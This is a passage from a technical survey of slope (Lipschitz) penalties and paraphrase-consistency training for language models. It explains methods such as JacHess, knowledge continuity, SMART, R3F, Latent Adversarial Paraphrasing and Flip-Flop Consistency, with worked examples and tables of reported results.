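Dividing by the distance makes no difference if every pair is equally far apart, because λ can absorb the constant. Terjék uses this to interpret virtual adversarial training, an earlier method that searches for the worst shift up to a fixed length and penalises the resulting KL divergence. If the worst shift always has that length and a true distance replaces KL, the method is a Lipschitz penalty with a threshold of zero.

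When the distances vary, the undivided penalty no longer measures a slope. Even a smooth model's outputs differ more between distant inputs, so distant pairs contribute most of the penalty. Those pairs are also the most likely to need different answers. The right λ then depends on the mix of pairs, so a developer who adds closer paraphrases may have to tune it again.

Leaving the distance out is reasonable anyway, because text has no agreed distance and a poor one would put the weight on the wrong pairs. Dividing by a small distance also amplifies noise. If sampling error alone produces a total variation of 0.01 between the outputs for two inputs 0.001 apart, the apparent slope is 10.

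Experiments offer little guidance on whether dividing by the distance helps. Terjék trained an image classifier with only 4,000 labelled examples. Virtual adversarial training at a fixed distance reached 82.5% accuracy, while his ratio, with distances varying from 1 to 10, reached 83.5%. He calls the gain not very significant. It may also not come from the division, because he replaced KL with a squared difference between scores as well.

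### Avoiding the constant function

A constant function has a slope of zero everywhere, so it minimises every penalty described so far. Finlay, Calder and colleagues define a regulariser as a quantity that is zero for constant functions and positive for all others. A penalty on sampled pairs can also be zero for non-constant functions. If every pair consists of two paraphrases, a model that answers each question correctly in both wordings can reach zero. The penalty alone does not favour that model over a constant one, so the task loss is needed to distinguish them.

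The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts in the total loss. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 has a task loss of 0.69 and no penalty. A useful model might have a task loss of 0.05 and a slope of 20, for a total of 0.05 + 20λ. The constant model has the lower total once λ exceeds 0.032.

Finlay, Calder and colleagues prove two general limits for a fully optimised model on its training data. The penalty raises the task loss by at most λ times the unpenalised model's slope, and the penalised model's slope is at most the constant model's loss divided by λ. In this example, λ = 0.01 raises the task loss by at most 0.2, and λ = 1 keeps the slope below 0.7.

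Another safeguard is to hold one output fixed as a reference. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the clean wording and 0.6 for the reworded one. If training can move both probabilities, they may converge on any value, including 0.5. Virtual adversarial training holds the clean output fixed during each step and moves only the other one. Terjék found this important for his image classifier, but not for his image generators.

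The reference can still drift if the developer recomputes it from the current model at every step. Using outputs saved before training prevents this, and a constant function cannot match them all if they differ from question to question. However, any mistake in the saved answers becomes a target for the reworded questions too.

### JacHess

Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, brought slope penalties to language models with a method called JacHess. It treats the token embeddings as the input and each layer's internal representation as an output. The penalty sums the Frobenius norms of the Jacobians across tokens and layers. It also includes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the slope changes. Random projections keep the computation manageable, and the Hessian part covers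 only a random sample of each layer's dimensions. The layers that were smoothest before fine-tuning get the largest weights.

The penalty needs no labels, so Jukić and Šnajder tried it both on the training examples and on 1,000 separate unlabelled texts. In the second case, they alternated it with ordinary training. They fine-tuned five models on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of short classification and similarity problems, and averaged five runs. The table gives the average GLUE score out of 100.

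| Model | No penalty | Jacobian of output scores, unlabelled text | JacHess, training examples | JacHess, unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 75.3 | 76.5 | 78.3 |
| OPT-125M | 69.4 | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 82.6 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 84.4 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 87.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 89.5 |

Training with JacHess on unlabelled text raised scores by 2 to 4.5 points. The extra text explains at most part of this gain, because further next-token training on unlabelled text raised Llama 2 only to 87.5. Flattening the output scores doesn't explain it either, since that slightly lowered Llama 2's result. Llama 2 scored 87.3 with only the Jacobian part of JacHess, so most of its gain depended on the Hessian. More smoothing didn't always help, as sampling 50 dimensions per layer instead of 10 cut the score from 89.5 to 88.0.

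Although the penalty acts on embeddings, some of the benefit carried over to damaged text. When Jukić and Šnajder replaced 20% of the tokens with an "unknown" marker, Llama 2 scored 82.9 with JacHess and 78.6 without it. Part of that difference existed before the damage, which lowered the score by 6.6 points with JacHess and 8.2 without it. JacHess also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy from 3.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

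Training took 3.2 times as long with JacHess when there was as much unlabelled text as training data, and about 1.22 times as long when there was a tenth as much. JacHess is one of the few methods for language models that penalise a slope directly, but these experiments didn't test paraphrases or generated text. A lower slope around each embedding is only indirect evidence that a model would answer a reworded question in the same way.

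### Knowledge continuity

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, avoid the problem of measuring distance between texts by using the model's own internal representations. Their penalty is:

average over pairs of [ |loss(x) − loss(x′)| / distance between the representations of x and x′ at layer k ]

The pairs are ordinary examples from the training data and may have different correct answers. The paper gives the example of "I am happy" and "I am sad", which have the same sentence structure but opposite sentiment. If they counted as close, a penalty on the output would push a sentiment classifier to treat them alike. Knowledge continuity requires only that their losses be similar, so a classifier that labels both perfectly has no penalty. A classifier that always predicts 90% "positive" is penalised, because its loss is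 0.11 on positive examples and 2.30 on negative ones. One that always predicts 50% is not, because its loss is the same on both.

During training, the method picks a layer at random for each batch, favouring layers that seem most vulnerable. It needs no search for a worst-case input, which made it up to three times as fast as an adversarial method called ALUM. Sun and colleagues tested it on film reviews with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words to change the model's verdict:

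| Model | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | ALUM | Knowledge continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.9% | 56.9% | 75.1% |
| GPT-2 | 63.9% | 49.4% | 87.8% |
| T5 | 53.9% | 67.1% | 89.3% |

Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose by just over a point for each model. The results were much weaker on ANLI, a set of difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Across three models and three rounds of questions, the change ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 4.4, except for one gain of 11.5.

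The accompanying guarantee is statistical. If the average ratio is below ε and an example lies within distance δ of a small reference set, the probability that its loss differs from the losses in that set by more than η on average is at most about εδ/η. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and η = 1, this bound is 5%. The guarantee covers examples drawn from the same distribution as the data, so it may not hold for rare or deliberately chosen wordings.

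Using internal distances also lets a model lower the penalty without becoming more consistent. If a layer doubles all its representations and the next layer halves its weights to compensate, every answer stays the same but the penalty falls by half. Normalising the distances prevents this, but the model can still lower the penalty by moving the representations of two paraphrases further apart, which is the opposite of what consistency training is meant to do.

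## Training pairs made from paraphrases

A paraphrase pair is useful for training only if the rewrite changes the wording without changing the right answer. The developer has to generate the rewrite and check it. If the penalty divides by the input distance, they must also decide how far apart the two texts are.

### Writing and checking a rewrite

In their study of 13 models, Faghih and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for several rewrites of each question, some with a new sentence structure and some in a different tone. They discarded rewrites whose word overlap with the original was 80% or more. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining rewrite asked for the same information, and a smaller model checked that the original and the rewrite each implied the other. A one-way check can miss lost information, since "Ann owns a dog" implies "Ann owns an animal" but not the reverse. Human annotators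 agreed with the results on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset.

A model that judges its own rewrites may miss its own mistakes, so Faghih and colleagues used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges in their later study. Errors also matter more in training than in testing, because a bad training pair teaches the model a wrong answer, rather than just slightly distorting a test score.

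An audit of 400 generated paraphrases in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 13 had different numbers from the original and six stopped in the middle of a sentence. Others solved part of the problem. One problem described someone who had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them, and the paraphrase mentioned "the remaining 3". The correct answer is the same, but the problem is easier, so a difference between the model's outputs for the two versions may have little to do with wording. *Say It Another Way* (2025) compared automatic filters with human judgement and found that the filters accepted too many synonym swaps and too many rewrites in a formal style.

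### Three distances for one pair

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that it is a proper metric, so a Lipschitz constant for text is well defined.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built classifiers that are Lipschitz in the strict sense with respect to Levenshtein distance, the number of character edits needed to turn one text into another. The safe distance is therefore a number of edits. For example, if one edit can change the top category's lead by at most 1 point, a lead of 2.5 points survives any two edits. Unlike the bounds on attention, their bound covers texts of different lengths. On a set of news articles, however, the method could guarantee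 a correct answer for only 38.8% of texts after one character edit and 13.9% after two. The classifiers were also small convolutional networks, not transformers.

Another option is to compare sentence embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a deployed filter that used this measure to detect changes of meaning. The filter missed all 56 altered instructions. In one, an order to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness became an order to administer it, but the similarity between the two versions was still 0.96.

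Suppose a model correctly reverses its answer to "Should this participant get the drug?", and the total variation between the two outputs is 0.9. In the table, only the change of verb counts as an edit.

| Input distance | Distance for this pair | Output change / distance |
|---|---|---|
| Words edited | 1 | 0.9 |
| Characters edited | 9 | 0.1 |
| Cosine distance | 0.039 | 23 |
| Constant | 1 | 0.9 |

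A penalty on ratios above 1 would be zero for this pair under three of the distances and large under cosine distance, although the model is right both times. Rescaling the cosine distance wouldn't help, because harmless rewrites in the same test had distances from 0.007 to 0.131, a range that includes the distance for this reversal.

Edit distance has a similar fault. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, while a thorough paraphrase replaces most of the words. In Frias's examples, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original, and a full paraphrase about 6%. Embedding similarity can have the same fault even when both changes are small. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which inserting "very well" into a sentence about grants produced a similarity to the original of 0.96, while negating the sentence produced 0.98.

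The best two of nine embedding model configurations did better, ranking a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time when word overlap was equal (chance is 50%). But Frias tested only ten pairs per condition, and switching to a better model did not make the filter work on new texts. An entailment model scored 83% on one set of texts but 53% on another, which is a reason not to rely on entailment checks alone.

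Dividing by either kind of distance makes checking errors worse. A paraphrase that reverses the meaning but passes the check counts as a close pair, so the model gets the heaviest penalty for answering it correctly. For equivalent pairs, a constant distance is a reasonable choice. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) shifts embeddings instead of using written paraphrases, partly because a prompt gives little control over a paraphrase's embedding distance.

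### Outputs of different lengths

Answer length is not a problem when every answer comes from a fixed list. The medical model in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* answers yes or no, so its consistency term compares just two probabilities. The term adds the KL divergences in both directions, so neither wording serves as the reference.

*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (Qiang, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) presented an early method for longer outputs. Its models turned requests to a voice assistant into an intent, such as setting an alarm, and details, such as the time. The loss had three terms: cross-entropy on the original request, cross-entropy on a rewritten version with the same correct label, and the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the two outputs. JS divergence is the average KL divergence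 from each distribution to their midpoint, which makes it symmetric.

When a training pair is made by swapping words, the two outputs have equal length, so the method compares them token by token. Paraphrases can lead to outputs of different lengths, so for these the method averages the next-token distributions across each output and compares the two averages. Averaging discards word order, so if a model is certain of every token, the outputs "from Boston to Denver" and "from Denver to Boston" have the same average distribution and a divergence of zero.

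Without labelled rewrites, the divergence recovered little of the accuracy lost to paraphrasing. The table shows how much each version recovered for LLaMA-7B on MASSIVE, a set of requests to an assistant.

| Added to ordinary training | Rewrites added | Recovered, intent | Recovered, details |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS divergence | 6,000 | 9% | 6% |
| Cross-entropy on rewrites | 6,000 | 31% | 45% |
| Both | 6,000 | 57% | 60% |
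| Cross-entropy on rewrites | 50,000 | 57% | 74% |

The divergence thus made a small set of labelled rewrites more useful, but a larger set did as well or better without it.

One success that Qiang and colleagues report is doubtful. Their similarity filter accepted "set a reminder for today at ten am" as a paraphrase of "create an alarm for today at ten am". The original model treated the reminder as a calendar entry, which seems sensible, but after consistency training it set an alarm instead.

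Reinforcement learning can compare finished texts directly. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards each answer for sharing words and short phrases with the answers to other paraphrases. This works for answers of any length, but here too an answer with the opposite meaning can share most of its words with the original. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (2024), Zhao, Yan and colleagues first fine-tuned models on reworded instructions, then used the models' own judgements to reward the better of several similar responses.

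### Choosing the answer to agree on

A loss that pulls several outputs together also needs a target value for them. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studies guard models, which score the safety of another model's responses. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41.

Pinneri and Louizos trained six guard models to give every paraphrase in a set the same score. When the target was the average score, verdicts flipped least often, but the models drifted towards calling everything safe and lost about 1% of their accuracy on a separate benchmark. A more cautious target depended on the spread of scores. If a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, this target excluded them and dropped to the 25th percentile. Flips still fell by 45% to 81% compared with the models before this training,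 and accuracy rose for five of the six.

The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Among responses that the larger Llama Guard and Granite Guardian models had scored as clearly safe, flips became more common after training, rising from 6% to 10% for Llama Guard and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian.

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, let a majority vote choose the target, so the method needs no correct labels. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question in five wordings and gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.2. Training then takes these steps:

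1. Take the most probable answer for each wording. "Yes" wins by four votes to one. If no answer had more than half the votes, the method would skip the question.
2. Apply cross-entropy to all five wordings, with "yes" as the target.
3. Select the wordings that favour "yes" most confidently. With a group size of three, these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with an average of 0.8.
4. Add a JS divergence within this group, which is 0.02 nats here.
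5. Add a KL divergence that pulls each remaining wording towards the group's average. It is 0.16 nats for the wording at 0.55 and 0.83 for the one at 0.2.

If all the wordings already agree with enough confidence, only the cross-entropy and the JS divergence apply. The example compares two answer options, but the actual divergences cover the whole vocabulary at each token of the majority answer. None of the terms divides by an input distance, so this is consistency training and not strictly a Lipschitz penalty.

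Hejabi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 11 classification datasets with 4 to 15 prompt templates each. They defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen templates produce the same answer, and measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall. The table gives average changes in percentage points. Swarm distillation, an older method, pulls all the variants towards their average.

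| Training | Agreement | Mean F1 | Spread of F1 across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.4 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| Majority cross-entropy only | +11.7 | +8.4 | −3.1 |
| Full Flip-Flop Consistency | +11.6 | +8.9 | −3.3 |

The two divergences raised F1 by half a point and did not improve agreement, so nearly all of the benefit came from training on the majority answer. On Llama-3.2-3B, the full method raised agreement by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0.

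Agreement can also rise as accuracy falls, because the majority answer may be wrong. On WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Llama's agreement rose from 59% to 65% while its F1 fell from 35 to 30. Hejabi and colleagues did not test open-ended answers or reasoning traces.

### Teaching a model to paraphrase for itself

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) used ordinary fine-tuning with no divergence term. The training examples included instructions to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the paraphrase led to the same option before answering.

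Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each rewrote multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the original and both rewrites with the options in eight orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama got one or two of the three versions right in every order. This selects questions that Llama answers inconsistently, so its low starting score is weak evidence of how it compares with other models.

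Choi's measure, XParaCon, starts from the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three versions of a question:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

A score of 2 corresponds to an average deviation of 0.25 and a score of 3 to 0.125, so each extra point halves the average deviation.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy before → after | XParaCon before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 |
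| | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 |
| | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 |
| | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases, but in one of those five Llama lost more than five points of accuracy. XParaCon is hard to interpret without accuracy figures. A model that is always wrong gets an infinite score because its accuracy doesn't vary, even if it picks a different wrong option each time. Before fine-tuning, Mistral had a higher XParaCon score than Llama in mathematics, although it was less than half as accurate.

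### Stability as a constraint

Paraphrasing a large body of text is expensive. To teach a model facts from specialised documents, *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) instead replaced random tokens in the model's training input but still trained it to predict the original next token.

They describe the method as a constraint. Training minimises the ordinary loss on clean text, on condition that corruption raises the loss by no more than ε on average. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the constraint into a penalty. Leaving out the constant term with ε, the objective is:

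total loss = clean loss + λ · (corrupted loss − clean loss)

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. With λ = 1, the clean loss cancels, leaving only the corrupted loss, which KItCAT uses. For example, if the clean loss is 0.5 and the corrupted loss is 0.9, the total is 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.9. Above λ = 1, the clean loss would have a negative weight, so training would reward bad predictions on clean text.

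Pulivarthi and colleagues call the constraint "related in spirit to Lipschitz continuity", but the resemblance is loose. A Lipschitz condition limits changes in both directions for every pair, while this constraint limits only the average increase in loss. Fixing λ at 1 also doesn't guarantee any particular ε. The method doesn't divide by the number of corrupted tokens, though this matters little when the corruption rate is constant and the texts have similar lengths.

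On questions about four sets of documents, random token replacement raised Mistral-7B's average score from 17.6% with ordinary training to 27.7%. Replacing tokens with plausible alternatives, which should preserve more of the meaning, raised it to only 23.0%. Qwen3-14B and Llama-2-7B gained only about two points or less. On one set, masking tokens matched training on ten times as many paraphrased documents (27.6% against 27.4%) with about 15% of the computation. Combining the two methods raised the score to 43.4%. These tests measure how many facts a model learned, not whether it answers reworded questions consistently.

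### A chain of near-synonyms

Even a set of carefully checked pairs can cause trouble if small differences in meaning add up. Take a rule about visiting hours, and ask whether a visitor who stays until seven has broken it. A sensible model might give these probabilities of "yes":

| Rule | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Visitors must leave by six. | 0.98 |
| Visitors are expected to leave by six. | 0.74 |
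| Visitors should leave by six. | 0.50 |
| Visitors are encouraged to leave by six. | 0.26 |
| Visitors may leave by six. | 0.02 |

A lenient judge could accept each rule as a paraphrase of the one before, even though the first and last mean different things. Automatic checks are weak on this kind of change. For example, replacing "must" with "should" was among the changes that the filter in Frias's audit handled worst.

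Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define consistency for paraphrases as strict invariance, meaning that related inputs must lead to equivalent outputs. Their formula scores a consistent pair 0 and an inconsistent pair −1, regardless of the distance between the inputs. Developers can impose invariance as a hard constraint or add it to the training objective with a weight λ. A hard constraint on neighbouring rules forces the same answer along the whole chain, because equality carries over from each pair to the next. Any single probability the model assigns to the whole chain is wrong by at least 0.48 at one end.

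A Lipschitz bound allows gradual change. If each step counts as a distance of 1, a constant of 0.24 permits every value in the table. A constant of 0.1 is too strict because it lets the two ends of the table differ by at most 0.4, which forces the model to be off by at least 0.28 at one of them.

An undivided penalty with a modest λ also allows the model's answer to change, and the choice of output distance affects how that change is spread across the pairs. Total variation adds up to 0.96 over the four neighbouring pairs, whether the answer changes gradually or all at once. KL divergence adds up to 0.93 nats for a gradual change and 3.74 nats for a single jump, so a KL penalty favours gradual change.

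The most probable answer still has to switch from "yes" to "no" somewhere along the chain. A test that counts flipped answers would record an inconsistency there, even though the model's probabilities change smoothly and sensibly, so a flip rate of zero is the wrong goal for borderline questions.

Experiments on repeated paraphrasing have produced different results on how far real chains drift. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), news articles quickly became less similar to the original, and did so fastest when three different models took turns. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that similarity usually dropped after the first rewrite and then stayed fairly steady, with a slight tendency to alternate between two levels. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found both continued drift and short cycles. Automatic similarity scores can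 miss a reversal of meaning, so a steady score doesn't prove that the meaning was preserved.

A simple precaution is to generate every rewrite from the original and check it against that original, as Faghih and colleagues did, instead of rewriting a rewrite. If each version is within distance 1 of the original, any two versions are at most 2 apart.

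## Training pairs made in embedding space: adversarial perturbation and interpolation

A developer can also make a training pair by shifting the embeddings of an existing text. This avoids having to generate and check a rewrite, and it lets the developer control the distance between the two inputs. But the shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, so a model that is smooth there may still be inconsistent on the wordings people use.

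### Searching for the worst nearby point

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, applied virtual adversarial training to the fine-tuning of language models. Their penalty on each example x is:

largest value of [ KL(f(x)‖f(x′)) + KL(f(x′)‖f(x)) ] over all x′ within ε of x

Training adds λ times the average penalty to the task loss. An inner search looks for the worst x′, and an outer step changes the weights to reduce the divergence there. Each batch goes through these steps:

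1. Add slight random noise to the embeddings. The search can't start at x itself, where the divergence is zero and so is its slope.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to x′, divide it by its largest entry, and move x′ along it with a step size of 10⁻³.
3. Clip every coordinate to within ε = 10⁻⁵ of its original value.
4. Hold x′ fixed and update the model's weights to lower the total loss.

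The step size is a hundred times the limit, so after clipping, most coordinates with a sizeable gradient end up exactly 10⁻⁵ above or below their starting values.

Jiang and colleagues write that the penalty is "essentially measuring the local Lipschitz continuity" of the model. This is nearly right, although a KL penalty at a fixed radius scales with the square of the local slope.

It also covers only a tiny region. A 50-token sentence in the smaller version of BERT has 50 × 768 = 38,400 coordinates, and shifting each by 10⁻⁵ moves the sentence a Euclidean distance of about 0.002, much less than replacing a single word would.

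SMART has a second component, which discourages large changes in the model's outputs from one training step to the next. On RTE, a small set of entailment questions, the smoothness penalty alone raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%, and the second component alone raised it to 70.8%. The evaluation set has 277 questions, so the two results differ by a single question. On the much larger MNLI, the smoothness penalty raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.4%, compared with 84.8% for the second component. The experiments did not measure whether the model answered reworded inputs consistently.

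### Random noise instead of a search

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) dropped the search for an adversarial perturbation. Its method, R3F, adds random noise to the embeddings and penalises the same two-way KL divergence. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, an ordinary training step takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes, R3F takes 4, and SMART with one search step takes 6.

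Random noise is a much weaker test of the steepest direction than an adversarial search. If a score adds up 10,000 coordinates with equal weight, the search can shift them all by ε in the same direction and change the score by 10,000ε. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so the typical change is 100ε, and the KL divergence is about 10,000 times smaller. Averaged over many draws, the noise penalty reflects the slope in every direction, much as random projections estimate the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian.

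R3F nevertheless matched or beat SMART on most of the benchmarks that Aghajanyan and colleagues tried. Their summarisation experiments are among the few tests of such a penalty on generated text. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 24.2 to 30.3 on Reddit posts but only from 44.2 to 44.4 on news articles.

Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022) later reported less favourable results for R3F in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*. They fine-tuned BERT on 13 tasks. R3F came within two points of standard fine-tuning on ten tasks and gained 2.3, 3.1 and 14.9 points on the other three. A simpler baseline, which adds noise to the embeddings and trains on the usual label with no divergence term, did at least as well as R3F on 12 of the 13. The paper promotes a rival method, which is neither R3F nor this baseline.

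### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

A shift of 10⁻⁵ is far too small to represent a paraphrase. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez introduce Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), a method for searching for much larger shifts that preserve meaning.

The idea came from an experiment on RobustAlpaca, a benchmark of 100 user queries with ten paraphrases each, which GPT-4 wrote and people checked. For each query, the researchers found the paraphrase to which Llama-2-13b-chat gave the worst answer, and measured how far its internal representation lay from that of the original query. Answer quality tended to fall as this distance grew, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36, and most of the variation in quality has other causes.

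LAP's inner loop adds a vector δ to the model's internal representations at one layer and tries to make it as long as possible:

maximise ‖δ‖, provided that |loss with δ − loss without δ| ≤ ε

The loss is the cross-entropy of a reference answer. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the search minimises:

−‖δ‖ + λ · ( |loss with δ − loss without δ| − ε )

The search alternates between adjusting δ and adjusting λ. When δ raises the loss by more than ε, λ grows, and the next adjustment of δ puts more weight on keeping the loss down. When the loss rises by less than ε, λ shrinks and δ can grow more freely.

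The outer loop then holds δ fixed and trains the weights to produce the reference answer despite the shift. LAP mixes these steps with ordinary fine-tuning. Any consistency comes from training both versions of the input towards the same answer. LAP is not a Lipschitz-type penalty, because it never compares two outputs.

SMART fixes the distance and searches for the largest change in output, while LAP limits the change in loss and searches for the greatest distance. Suppose that limit, ε, is 0.05, and the loss rises by 0.5 per unit of distance in one direction and by 0.01 in another. LAP's search can go only 0.1 units in the first direction but 5 in the second, so it favours the direction in which the loss already changes little.

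The limit on the loss is also an imperfect stand-in for meaning. "Name a fruit" and "Name a red fruit" are different requests, but "apple" may have the same loss for both. The limit can also exclude the paraphrases that the model handles badly, because they usually make the reference answer less likely and so raise the loss.

Fu and Barez tested LAP on the written paraphrases in RobustAlpaca. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each answer was to beat GPT-4's answer to the original query. The worst-case win rate takes the lowest figure for each query and averages over queries:

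| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B (40 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Added written paraphrases | 1.77% | 1.64% | 2.50% |
| Consistency loss on written paraphrases | 3.09% | 1.00% | 1.36% |
| Latent shifts of limited length | 2.04% | 1.38% | 2.50% |
| LAP | 1.99% | 1.59% | 4.01% |

LAP's gain over ordinary fine-tuning is therefore about 0.5 to 4 percentage points. Winning one more query outright adds 1 point with 100 queries and 2.5 points with 40. A separate comparison in the same paper lists LAP on Llama-3-8B at 4.98% instead of 1.99%. If the method's score can differ by three points between experiments, gains of 0.5 and 1.6 points are weak evidence.

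In that separate comparison, removing the limit on the loss cut the worst-case win rate to 1.56%, which suggests that the limit helps despite its faults. On Llama-3-8B, the consistency loss gave the highest worst-case win rate but lowered the average from 15.4% to 11.6%, while LAP's average was 15.5%. Even with LAP, the same model won 49.8% of the time on each query's best wording but only 2.0% on its worst.

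### An adversary in reinforcement learning

*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends adversarial search to reinforcement learning for models that answer questions about images. Its method, PIRL, picks one of five prompt templates and searches for a harmful shift around the template's embeddings. It then penalises the token-by-token KL divergence between the outputs for the shifted and unshifted prompts. PIRL also changes the reward so that a wrong answer in the right format no longer scores the same as an unreadable one.

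The comparison is with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy over seven tests.

| Training | Standard prompts | Changed templates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| GRPO, one template | 52.2% | 49.2% |
| GRPO, five templates | 51.5% | 50.4% |
| PIRL | 52.8% | 52.7% |

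Ordinary GRPO improved accuracy on the standard prompts but left the model slightly worse than before on changed ones. PIRL kept nearly all of its gain on the changed prompts. This may not be due to the adversary, though. Tang and colleagues say their tests of individual components do not establish that the adversary is needed on top of the five templates.

They also require only the final answer to stay the same, but use the token-by-token penalty as a practical substitute for this requirement. When a model writes out its reasoning, the penalty also discourages harmless differences between traces that lead to the same answer.

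### Correcting the average shift

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) estimated how far random changes to a prompt move an output on average, then subtracted that amount. They call this method debiasing, and it does not change the model's slope.

The function f(x) = x² shows why this can help. Its slope at zero is zero, but a shift of 0.1 in either direction raises the output by 0.01. Both errors are positive, so they don't cancel, and subtracting 0.01 corrects both. But it also makes the output at zero, the clean input, too low by 0.01.

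Their theory covers m examples with noise of at most c in each of n coordinates. With probability at least 1 − φ, no output changes by more than:

C + cγ√(2n · ln(2m/φ))

Here γ is the Lipschitz constant and C is the limit on the average shift. A true Lipschitz constant limits every change, and therefore the average, so C can't exceed γ times the greatest length of the noise. Zhou and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a small Lipschitz constant doesn't ensure robustness by itself because C may be large. Their warning does apply to penalties on the slope at the clean input. For x², such a penalty would be zero at x = 0, even though noise would still change the output.

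In the experiments, the correction was a linear function of the model's internal features. Ridge regression can fit such a function without retraining the model. The tasks were classification problems with one-token answers, chosen because altered prompts had lowered accuracy on them. All percentages below except the share recovered are relative to accuracy on clean prompts.

| Model | Change to the prompt | Accuracy lost | Share of the loss recovered | Effect on clean prompts |
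|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| | Text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| | Text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| | Text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The text changes were typing errors, markup and odd or invisible characters, so the results don't cover paraphrases. For Llama and Olmo, correcting for text changes had a major drawback, so a developer would want it only if damaged prompts were common.

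A preliminary test used GSM8K's arithmetic problems, which required longer answers. In this test, text changes lowered Qwen's accuracy by 34.3 points. Correcting its eighth layer recovered 69% of that loss, but the same correction at layer 32 lowered accuracy further.

### The straight line between two inputs

Interpolation makes new inputs between two existing ones. In its best-known form, mixup, training blends both the inputs and the labels:

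x̃ = αx + (1 − α)x′ and ỹ = αy + (1 − α)y′

With α = 0.75, the new input is three quarters of the way from x′ to x, and its label gives y three times the weight of y′. The principle is that a robust classifier should behave smoothly between any two training examples (Kim, Jeong and Cho, 2021, *LINDA*). Interpolation consistency training replaces the labels with the model's own predictions for x and x′, so it also works on unlabelled data.

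The linear target is directly connected to the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 at one input and 0.1 at another input 2 units away. The table compares a steady change in probability along the path between them with a change confined to the middle tenth of the path.

| Distance from the first input | Steady change | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
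| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
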